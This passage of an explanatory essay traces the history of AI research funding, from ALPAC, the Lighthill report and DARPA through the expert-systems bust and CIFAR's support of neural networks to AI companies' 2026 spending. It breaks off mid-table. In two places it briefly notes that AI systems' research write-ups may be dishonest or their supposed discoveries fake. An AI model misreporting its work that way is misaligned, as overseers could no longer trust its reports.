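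Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Including other developers' models in the calculation lowered the estimated speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. Google and Anthropic may differ in how much they have automated, or they may just measure progress differently.

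Neither company's figures suggest that AI has replaced the slowest parts of research. AI as Normal Technology uses Amdahl's law to explain why those parts matter so much. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If half of the work becomes a hundred times as fast, the overall pace not quite doubles. If 80% of the work does, the overall speed-up is still less than fivefold. The remaining work could include waiting for a large training run to finish, or having a person check whether an AI system's write-up is honest.

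### Paying for automated research

Fundamental research would still cost money if automated researchers did it. In TasteVal, 40 hours on one chip cost about $100, which was roughly 1% of the cost of a human expert's attempt but more than a third of the cost of an attempt by Opus 5.5. Experiments on frontier models need thousands of chips, so as automated researchers become cheaper, chips will make up nearly all of the cost. A company that uses all of its data center capacity to serve customers will have none left for the experiments that its models propose.

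Field and colleagues heard this in ten of their interviews. Some researchers expected labs to keep their best models for internal work, because the chips would be worth more used for research than for serving customers. A startup founder disagreed, saying that holding a model back is expensive and that labs need growing revenue to raise more money each year. Product income can pay for future research, but only if managers reserve enough chips for work that no customer has asked for, which they already find difficult.

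The plan would look unlikely to work if new models, tested on methods published after their training, kept achieving only a small part of the gain that human researchers achieved. The same would be true if labs handed over more and more of their research to AI while their models improved no faster. Epoch AI intends to expand and repeat its test, so evidence on the first point may come fairly soon.

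A company that closes its exploratory groups because it expects AI to replace them is betting on when that will happen. The hypothetical group of fifty researchers described earlier would have cost OpenAI about half a percent of its 2025 R&D spending. Keeping the group wastes that money if automation comes early. But if automation comes five years late, a company that closed its group will have spent those years without the people most likely to find a new method, or to notice when an AI system's supposed discovery is fake.

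## What did the government funding cuts of 1966 to 1974 do to AI research?

A company that closes its exploratory groups today is repeating a decision that governments made between 1966 and 1974. In those years, public funders in the United States and Britain lost patience with several kinds of AI research and either stopped paying for them or demanded practical results. Machine translation research in the United States lost most of its public funding, and a few famous laboratories had much less freedom in their work. Interest in AI kept growing in the years that followed, so it is doubtful whether they fit the name "first AI winter" that popular histories give them.

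### Machine translation and ALPAC

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. It handled only 49 carefully chosen sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, but newspapers treated it as a breakthrough. American agencies badly wanted to read Soviet science, so over the next decade the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for research on machine translation and related subjects at about a dozen institutions.

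By 1963 the three agencies wanted outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two other members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC accepted two reasons for funding machine translation research. It could be challenging science relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or better performance. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded it for the second reason, so it judged machine translation as a product.

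Machine translation was a poor product. In one test, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output helped, but the Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, compared with $33 for human translation by contractors. There was no shortage of translators either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation, so even a perfect machine that cost nothing to run could not have saved more.

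The committee recommended continued support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, whether or not it helped translators. Before publication, reviewers worried that officials would cut this research too, so Pierce added a request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centers. That was more than the agencies had been spending on machine translation, about $20 million over ten years by the committee's count.

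In *ALPAC*, John Hutchins (1996) concludes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. The report also convinced the public and other scientists that the subject was hopeless, and for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in it. Hutchins thinks the true cost of the research was closer to $12 million or $13 million, less than the committee's total, because that total included linguistics research with little connection to translation, and much of the Air Force's money had probably gone into computer equipment.

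The committee may not deserve all the blame for the cuts. The journalist Bryce Nelson (1967) reported that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and reducing their spending for four or five years. The grants that ALPAC listed only partly support this. Adding them up by year gives these amounts for the two largest payers:

| Year | Air Force | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $1.50 million | $0.62 million |
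| 1960 | $1.40 million | $0.41 million |
| 1961 | $0.93 million | $0.65 million |
| 1962 | $0.56 million | $0.97 million |
| 1963 | $0.60 million | $1.21 million |
| 1964 | $2.05 million | $1.51 million |
| 1965 | $0.68 million | $0.54 million (to June) |

The Air Force cut back sharply after 1959, but the NSF's spending rose every year from 1961 to 1964, and together they spent more in 1964 than in any earlier year. The Air Force then cut its spending by two thirds in 1965, before the committee had published anything. Several projects had also ended by then, including Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. The report therefore ended a program that was already in trouble.

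Some machine translation research continued at Wayne State University until 1972, at the University of Texas until 1975, and in Europe and Japan. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited machine translations because they arrived much sooner than human ones. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian, when businesses were starting to trade in many languages.

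The committee was right on the practical question. The head of the Georgetown project told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years, and it took decades. But translation later proved a very good problem for fundamental research, and work on it produced both attention and the transformer. Nobody could have built either with the computers and text available in 1966, so the cuts can't have delayed them by fifty years. But the cuts left few Americans working on the problem while computers improved.

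### The Lighthill report

The most important British center for AI was at the University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie's group was trying to build a robot that could see, handle objects and use common sense. The group's main potential funder was the Science Research Council, which paid for most scientific research in British universities. In September 1971 the council's head, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill agreed to review the field of AI.

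Lighthill worked on the review for 39 days and consulted dozens of scientists. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, complained in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill named these scientists without referring to any specific papers. McCarthy also noted that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the subject.

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was automation for practical purposes, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C used computers to study the brain and the mind. Category B, which he called the bridge, was supposed to connect the other two, mainly by building robots. He thought A and C had achieved something, although less than people had hoped, and that B had failed. He expected that within 25 years A and C would merge into engineering, psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would give up on B.

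Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^10 possible plans of ten steps and 10^13 plans of thirteen steps. A program that has to examine every plan can therefore look only three steps further ahead in the same time on a computer a thousand times as fast. Programs that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, and faster machines would hardly help. AI researchers already knew this, and much of their work was on ways to ignore most of the plans. Lighthill argued that these shortcuts depended on detailed knowledge of a particular problem, so they did not amount to a general science of intelligence.

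The council published the survey, with responses from four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). One of them, Roger Needham, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, thought AI's main scientific value was that it forced researchers to state theories of thinking precisely enough to test. Michie objected strongly and continued to into the 1980s. Eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers to protest.

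In the usual account, the report led the British government to end support for AI at most universities, leaving only Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with Alvey, a £350 million computing program. This account doesn't give budgets from before and after the report, so it is hard to tell how much money British AI research lost.

Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, examined Lighthill's and Michie's papers and found the review less independent than it appeared. The council had guided Lighthill before he started. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried about costs, and there was serious conflict inside the Edinburgh group. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, writing in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away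 from Michie's laboratory.

Agar's evidence supports the steer better than it supports Haigh's stronger claim, because Lighthill had his own reasons for reaching the same conclusion. Throughout his career he believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems. Category B had no industry waiting for its results and no part of nature to explain, so it failed his test almost by definition. Yet Michie's group did have commercial interests, having helped start a company that sold software for POP-2, a programming language developed at Edinburgh. Agar also points out that Lighthill's three categories closely resemble a diagram in Michie's report to the council several years earlier, in which a bridge marked with a question mark connected automation to brain research.

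The report did not destroy AI at Edinburgh. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill took credit for helping it flourish there by allowing the university to reorganize while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own work, so his claim needs other support. The month before, Needham and a colleague had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. They evidently thought the group was still worth building on but short of people and equipment.

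### DARPA asks for military results

American AI depended even more on one funder. According to the National Academies, most federal support came from the Defense Department, especially its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, at times called DARPA). In the 1960s the agency reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

ARPA also gave its researchers unusual freedom. They did not have to compete formally for grants or promise specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, came from the small circle of people he funded. He had taught at MIT, gave it a great deal of ARPA money, and later returned to its faculty.

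In return, researchers made the agency very large promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every job in an organization in "much less than 25 years". The roboticist Hans Moravec later described how such claims trapped researchers. They delivered less than they had promised, but felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

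Congress changed the rules for defense research funding for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many politicians thought the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment, usually dated to 1969, required defense-funded research to have a direct military purpose. Haigh gives 1973 as the date of the law that restricted ARPA. The NSF took on more of the responsibility for basic research, but it had made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s, so it had little experience supporting a field like AI.

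DARPA's biggest disappointment was speech understanding. In 1971 it began a five-year program to build systems that could recognize speech from a limited vocabulary almost as fast as people talked. The agency hoped pilots could eventually give their aircraft spoken commands. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system came closest to the program's goals, but it relied on a set of possible sentences defined in advance, which made it hard to use for anything else.

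Three teams demonstrated four systems in 1976, at the end of the program's five years, so DARPA can't have closed the whole program in 1974. Accounts commonly say the agency felt cheated and canceled a $3 million-a-year contract that year. It may have canceled one contract early or refused to pay for a successor. Either way, the research was worth more than DARPA thought at the time. Companies later used methods from the Carnegie Mellon work in commercial speech recognition, a $4 billion market by 2001.

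By 1974, researchers found it hard to get funding for AI research that had no specific use. Moravec recalled that some DARPA staff wanted to teach researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing". DARPA still funded AI, but preferred projects such as autonomous tanks and systems for managing battles. It returned to large-scale spending in the 1980s with its Strategic Computing Initiative.

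Technology's Stories' *AI Evolution* gives the familiar explanation that AI's pioneers made promises they couldn't keep and ARPA lowered its expectations. This is true but incomplete, because it omits the amendment that required military-funded research to have a military purpose. Even a field that had kept its promises would have had to find such a purpose or a new funder. Some writers also credit Lighthill with making American officials more skeptical, but if the amendment dates from 1969, American policy began to change before he was asked to write his report.

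### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew by an average of about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it.

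Between 1969 and 1978, SIGART became more than five times as large while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50%, so the growth of computing does not fully explain SIGART's growth. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh also found that use of the term "artificial intelligence" in books stalled in the mid-1960s, usually remembered as a golden age, and then grew steadily through the 1970s.

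In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh suggests that the idea of an AI winter came from the people who wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches. Most of them worked at the few laboratories that had received large contracts through informal agreements. These laboratories did suffer, and according to a summary of a later interview on the podcast network TWiT, Haigh accepts that there was a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. But AI was spreading to many other universities and countries, where researchers had never had that much funding.

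Haigh's figures don't show how much money the field received. People could also join SIGART for the price of a subscription without doing any research, and books that mocked AI would have added to the number of times the term appeared. Haigh presents the figures as a first step. A proper test would need yearly budgets and the numbers of researchers and papers.

Still, an AI winter is supposed to be a sharp fall in both funding and interest, and these figures make a general fall in interest very unlikely. They do not refute the claims that DARPA cut back at the leading laboratories and that machine translation lost most of its American funding. In a later Communications of the ACM column, Haigh reserves the term "winter" for the two-decade slump that followed the 1980s boom.

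Membership growth also doesn't measure what researchers worked on. A field can gain thousands of members while its most ambitious projects shrink, especially those that need a robot or an expensive computer. If that happened in AI in the 1970s, the cuts changed the field's direction more than its pace, because researchers at the best-equipped laboratories had to move toward problems with an obvious use.

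### Why one decision could end a line of research

Haigh writes that AI depended so heavily on the opinions of a few officials because most of the work took place at a handful of well-connected laboratories, the research needed large computers, and it had produced little that a company could sell. Researchers who lost a grant had few other sources of funding.

A line of research is less likely to lose all its funding when it has several funders who decide independently. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of deciding that the research is hopeless. With only one funder, the research has a 30% chance of losing all its money. With five independent funders paying equal shares, it still loses 30% of its money on average, but the chance of losing everything falls to about 0.2%. If all five follow the advice of the same committee, the chance of losing everything is 30% again.

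American machine translation was in this last position. Its several funders had formed a joint group and asked one committee, ALPAC, for advice. British AI depended mainly on one council, which asked one mathematician, James Lighthill. Both gave partly sound advice, and neither wanted to end all the research. But once the main funder withdrew, researchers moved to other subjects, and the work was hard to restart if the advice turned out to be wrong.

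Concentrated funding had advantages too. The office that funded AI through informal agreements also paid for early work on the internet, computer graphics and timesharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. A cautious committee might have rejected some of that research. But the power to fund unusual ideas quickly also lets an agency withdraw the money quickly.

Neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, received very little funding in the 1970s. Frank Rosenblatt had developed early ones, called perceptrons, with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about what simple perceptrons could not do. Both worked at MIT, where ARPA was funding a rival approach based on logic and symbols. Researchers already knew that networks with several layers could overcome these limits, but nobody knew how to train them. More funding would have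 paid more people to look for a training method, though they might not have found one. The method that worked, backpropagation, became widely known only in 1986, through research funded partly by the Navy and charitable money.

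## How did AI research fare through the expert systems boom and the bust that followed?

In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on AI for the first time. Most wanted to use a method that already seemed to work, the expert system, rather than look for new ones, so the episode is the closest precedent for companies deploying a known kind of AI at scale. The boom was over by about 1990, and many of the firms that sold the technology failed. Research continued with less money. Neural networks, which eventually took over the field, came from groups that had received little of the boom's money.

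### How an expert system worked

An expert system makes decisions by applying rules that its builders collected from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built some of the first, including Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, turned the answers into if-then rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules behind it and went back to the expert. Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, according to historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

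The best-known commercial example was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers as collections of parts, so someone had to check that each order was complete and decide where every part would go. In *R1* (McDermott, 1980), he counted about 420 components with roughly eight relevant properties each, or more than 3,300 facts. The job also required knowing how the parts fit together, and nobody had written much of that down. McDermott extracted 480 of the program's 772 rules from DEC's experts.

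One of the rules deals with disk drives, which connect to the computer through shared data channels called buses. In simplified form:

*If* the current task is to assign drives to buses, a one-port drive is waiting, no two-port drive is waiting, and some bus already has a drive and room for another, *then* assign the waiting drive to that bus.

XCON kept a list of facts about the order. At each step it found the rules whose conditions all matched the list, chose the most specific one, and carried out its action. That changed the list, so different rules applied at the next step. A step took about 0.15 seconds, so a thousand steps would take two and a half minutes. XCON rarely had to try out alternatives, so it avoided most of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had complained about.

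XCON replaced DEC's long process of reviewing and testing orders and shortened delivery times by months. DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving about $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC itself claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system, while another common account gives $40 million over six years, so the true figure is hard to pin down.

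DEC paid to develop XCON, but the public had helped fund earlier stages of the method the company was deploying. DARPA had sponsored the research behind the programming language XCON was written in.

### Where the money went

Senator (2026) reports in *Implications for AI Research* that typical estimates put commercial investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. IBM, General Motors, General Electric and others built systems for their own use. Because most of this money went to in-house departments, the firms that sold AI software were smaller than the excitement around them suggested. Someone who was closely involved with these vendors recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the expert systems business never became very large.

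Many vendors sold "shells", which were expert systems without rules. Customers were supposed to add their own experts' knowledge. Feigenbaum cofounded three AI companies, and John McDermott founded one.

Other companies sold hardware. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, which ran poorly on ordinary computers. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT's AI laboratory, which DARPA funded almost entirely, built machines designed to run Lisp. In 1980, people from the laboratory founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), to sell them. The market reached $200 million in 1986, according to Phillips's *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999). Symbolics had 58% of it and LMI 13%, and Texas Instruments and Xerox had most of the rest. Investors put more than $70 million into Symbolics and about $40 million into LMI.

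Governments joined the boom, largely in response to Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a plan to develop intelligent computers by the early 1990s, including some that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, and in 1983 he published a book with Pamela McCorduck warning that Japan could overtake the United States in computing. He may well have believed this, but his companies also stood to gain from more spending on expert systems.

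The campaign worked, and in 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, new kinds of computers and AI. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them companies. One of its test cases was a military vehicle that could drive itself. Haigh writes that the program was based on the assumption that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware.

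### Why the boom ended

That assumption was wrong for expert systems, because a faster computer could apply the rules more quickly but people still had to write them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, although McDermott had concluded in 1980 that "refining and extending the system's knowledge is quite easy."

Rules were expensive to maintain partly because they could interfere with one another. A new rule might apply in unforeseen situations and take precedence over an old rule that had worked. A program with 772 rules has almost 298,000 pairs of rules, and doubling the rules roughly quadruples the pairs. XCON reduced this problem by dividing the job into tasks and applying only the rules for the current task. But DEC kept introducing new products, and each could require changes to the rules.

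If the 59 people cost $100,000 each, including overhead, DEC spent about $6 million a year on them. That is small compared with savings of $40 million a year, but it is nearly all of the lower estimate, which works out to less than $7 million a year. Most companies had fewer orders to check than DEC, so they had less to gain from each rule. They also had trouble hiring specialists, whose wages had risen because of the boom.

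Expert systems could also fail badly outside the situations their rules covered. Suppose DEC had introduced a disk drive with three ports. The rules for drives with one or two ports wouldn't have applied, and the program might have left the drive out of the design without warning. A technician would probably have noticed, but a doctor relying on a medical program might not notice a similar mistake. Adding rules would fix a particular gap, but nobody could list every unusual case in advance.

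The researcher Doug Lenat tried to solve this problem by giving a program common sense. His Cyc project began in the 1980s with backing from an industry consortium. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has about 30 million rules, but it never reached the point where it could learn the rest that way, partly because its builders could not make so much knowledge consistent.

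Even accurate expert systems often solved only a small part of a customer's problem. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which doctors spend so little of their day on that automating it would save little time. Large companies also kept their records in databases that early expert systems didn't work well with. And customers who bought a shell, which was expert system software without the knowledge, discovered that most of the cost was in adding that knowledge.

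Relational databases, which store records in linked tables, also moved from research laboratories to start-ups such as Oracle at around this time. They became standard in business, so customers hadn't simply lost interest in new software. Haigh's comparison suggests that the trouble lay in expert systems themselves, though the AI companies also made plenty of mistakes. Symbolics began selling a new model before it was ready, which stopped customers from ordering the old one, and in 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices that it soon didn't need.

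Lisp machines also faced competition from ordinary computers, which were catching up. Companies such as Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers and could spend more on improving them. Tom Knight, one of the original designers at MIT, told Phillips that a Symbolics machine was much better for writing AI programs but cost about twice as much as a Sun. The price of Symbolics machines fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted one had one.

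LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Texas Instruments stopped selling its Lisp machines in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in January 1993. Phillips's figures suggest that the industry was worth less than $250 million and took about six years to fail, although popular histories often say that it was worth half a billion dollars and disappeared in a single year.

In 1984 Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, described a worst case in which the military vehicles would "fail to roll," Japan's Fifth Generation project would come to nothing, start-ups would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term AI. He considered this unlikely, but much of it happened. Jack Schwarz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut AI funding "deeply and brutally," in McCorduck's words. DARPA abandoned its main autonomous vehicle project at the end of that year. In 1992, as the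 Fifth Generation project was winding down, the New York Times reported that Japan had spent more than $400 million on it and was offering the software free to anyone.

The public programs did leave useful work behind. DARPA funded Navlab, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon that later researchers built on. Another project produced DART, a program that helped the US military plan transport during the Gulf War. Its supporters claim that DART alone saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years, though that estimate depends on guesses about what the military would otherwise have done. Schwarz wanted DARPA to support only technologies that were already gaining momentum. That may be a sensible way to get results quickly, but it does little for ideas still years from working.

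### What disappeared and what survived

Most of the vendors disappeared or became parts of other firms. The rule-based method survived under other names. In the 1990s programmers called it "business logic," and database companies such as Oracle added rule processing to their products. Phillips took her title from an industry joke that people stopped calling a program AI once it worked.

University research shrank but didn't collapse. Haigh found no sign that AI courses vanished or that established professors left for other areas of computing in large numbers. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reports that grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and postdocs. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999, and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Most of this evidence comes from the United States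 and Britain, but in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The field also became more varied. Two general conferences had dominated it in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread across about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, vision and neural networks. Judea Pearl, at the University of California, developed a way for programs to reason with probabilities instead of rules that treated every statement as true or false. His main book came out in 1988, and probability became central to AI teaching in the 1990s. The bust therefore cost the field money but made its researchers more willing to try other approaches. More researchers would probably have kept writing rules if expert systems had stayed profitable.

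Speech recognition improved throughout the bust, in large part because of one company, IBM. It had taken up the subject in the 1970s, hoping to create demand for its large computers. Fred Jelinek's group there collected a huge amount of text and calculated how likely each word was to follow another, rather than trying to write down the rules of English. These probabilities helped the program choose between words that sounded alike. Much of the text came from an antitrust case against IBM, for which the company had put 100 million words of legal documents into machine-readable form.

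By 1984 IBM could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. A company that expected quick returns might have stopped the research at that point. But computers became cheaper, and by about 1992 statistical methods had replaced handwritten rules in much of language research. Former members of the speech groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon then built a dictation program that ran on home computers by the end of the decade.

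IBM did not call this work AI, so the loss of faith in AI didn't affect it much. IBM also had a reason to be patient. The research used the kind of computer the company sold, so IBM could profit even if rivals copied the method.

### Who paid for neural networks

Neural networks had almost no place in the boom. Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook took two sentences to dismiss programs that learn from an initially random network, saying that none had succeeded. The researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s were mostly trying to understand the human mind. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded work by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton on models of human cognition, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*. Golden Goose Award's *Geoffrey Hinton, James L. McClelland, David E. Rumelhart* adds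 that the Sloan Foundation, a private charity, paid to bring together a group of young scientists that included Hinton.

Interest in neural networks rose for several years after the 1986 paper on backpropagation. Bell Laboratories trained its handwriting networks on data from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. But in the 1990s researchers found other learning methods that were easier to use and often worked at least as well. Neural networks went out of fashion again because of these methods rather than the bust.

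By then Hinton was in Canada. He had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defense. He later told the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) that its offer of a fellowship was another reason. CIFAR uses public and private money to support groups of researchers at different universities. Canada's main science funder, NSERC, also supported him. The Walrus' *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think* reports that Hinton credited NSERC with funding curiosity-driven research with no obvious industrial use.

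In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years, and Yann LeCun was another early member. Its stated aim was to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and use that knowledge to build machines that learn as people do. Sandusky (2024) reports in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that the program held its first summer school in 2005, with 28 participants. More than 2,700 people have since attended the school and its successors.

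CIFAR gave the program about $10 million over ten years, probably in Canadian dollars. The 1980s programs were far larger, even before adjusting for inflation:

| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' investment in expert systems | 1985 | about $1 billion |
| Sales of Lisp machines | 1986 | $200 million |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | about $1 billion |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1981–1992 | more than $400 million |
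| Britain's Alvey program, all computing | from 1983 | £350 million |
| CIFAR's neural network program | 2004–2014 | about $10 million |

If twenty researchers had shared CIFAR's money equally, each would have received $50,000 a year. That might pay for a student and some travel, but not for a laboratory. Universities and other funders must have covered most of the cost of the research, so the revival cost far more than CIFAR's $10 million. CIFAR's particular contribution was to bring together researchers whose colleagues mostly thought they were wasting their time.

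### Patience or hardware?

Patient funders may have saved neural networks, and some accounts describe CIFAR as practically the only organization that backed them at the time. Another possibility is that neural networks needed more computing power and data than anyone had in the 1990s, and would have succeeded once these became cheap, no matter who had funded them.

Hinton attributes the revival to "better hardware and more data and a slight improvement in the techniques," in an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*. AlexNet, the image classifier he built in 2012 with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used all three. Its basic design and training method were already more than twenty years old.

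The hardware came from video games. A graphics chip draws a scene by doing the same arithmetic on many pixels at once, and training a neural network also consists largely of doing simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Gamers had paid for years of improvements to these chips, so a university group could buy a great deal of computing power for about a thousand dollars. Training AlexNet took about six days on two of these chips. If the computing power available for that price had doubled every two years, the same training would have taken more than six months in 2002 and almost 17 years in 1992.

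The data came from ImageNet, a collection of hand-labeled photographs. The contest AlexNet entered provided about 1.2 million of them for training. Earlier collections in computer vision often had only a few thousand, which a network with AlexNet's 60 million weights could have memorized. Funding Hinton's group in the 1990s could not have made AlexNet practical then unless the funder had also paid for a supercomputer and an enormous labeling project.

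However, hardware doesn't explain who won the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, because every team had the same photographs and could buy the same chips. The winners in the first two years relied on image features designed by people. In 2012 AlexNet won with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best team. Hinton's students, who built AlexNet, knew how to train large networks because their group had never stopped working on the problem. Similarly, in 2009 Hinton and two graduate students had spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech recognition system that the company had been developing for more than ten years.

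The case for CIFAR is weaker, since important work was also done outside its program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won a 2011 contest in recognizing traffic signs with neural networks run on graphics chips, a year before AlexNet. Schmidhuber has long argued that the Canadian group gets too much credit. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he complains that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio cite one another heavily, and insists that people who popularize a method shouldn't get credit for inventing it. He has an interest in the dispute, since some of the credit would go to him. But the traffic sign result alone makes it likely that neural networks would have revived at about the same time without CIFAR.

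If nobody had paid for neural network research after 1990, the revival would probably still have come, but later. The 1986 paper was in university libraries, and someone with a graphics chip would eventually have tried its method. That person would have had to rediscover many practical details, such as how to set the initial weights and how to stop a large network from memorizing its examples. A delay of five or ten years seems plausible, though nobody can test this.

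Neural networks also had several funders who decided independently, unlike American machine translation in the 1960s. An American agency interested in psychology, a Canadian research council, a telephone company and a Swiss laboratory each had their own reasons for supporting the work, and most didn't need it to succeed as AI.

The public funders captured little of the commercial value. In early 2013, Google bought the small company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up after their ImageNet result. The journalist Cade Metz reported that Google paid $44 million, more than four times what CIFAR had spent on its whole program in ten years. But Canada kept many of the researchers, and in 2017 it launched a national AI strategy around them, with institutes in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton.

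## Could disappointing returns bring another AI winter?

By early December 2026, AI shares had fallen a long way in two months, but there was nothing like an AI winter, in which both funding and interest drop sharply. Companies now look likely to keep funding AI but buy chips more slowly. A general winter looks unlikely, mainly because customers have started paying for much of the research, though their money protects product work better than exploratory work.

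### What the companies have promised to spend

Capital spending is money for things that last for years, such as data centers and the chips inside them. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, about $740 billion, is 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the same companies in 2025. Some of the money is for things other than data centers and chips, such as Amazon's warehouses.

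These four companies and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than their businesses bring in. If the four raised their spending by another 80% in each of the next two years, they would spend $2.4 trillion in 2028, so spending growth will almost certainly slow even if AI does well.

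Anthropic is much smaller than these companies but has made commitments on a similar scale, with contracts to buy or lease about $800 billion of compute in future years. Parekh lists about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's TPU chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion with Google Cloud. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, about a sixth of what it had committed to pay.

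Anthropic has since gone public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began on November 19, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough to sell about 980 million at $83. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that this raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market listing. Extra shares and a private sale brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

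Some of that, probably about $2 billion, went to cofounders who sold their own shares. Adding the rest to the June figure gives Anthropic roughly $250 billion, before fees and whatever it has earned or spent since.

How long this would last depends on when the $800 billion falls due. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at its third-quarter rate, about $68 billion a year, and its costs other than compute also stayed the same:

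| | $800 billion due over 5 years | $800 billion due over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bill per year | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| Other costs per year | $31 billion | $31 billion |
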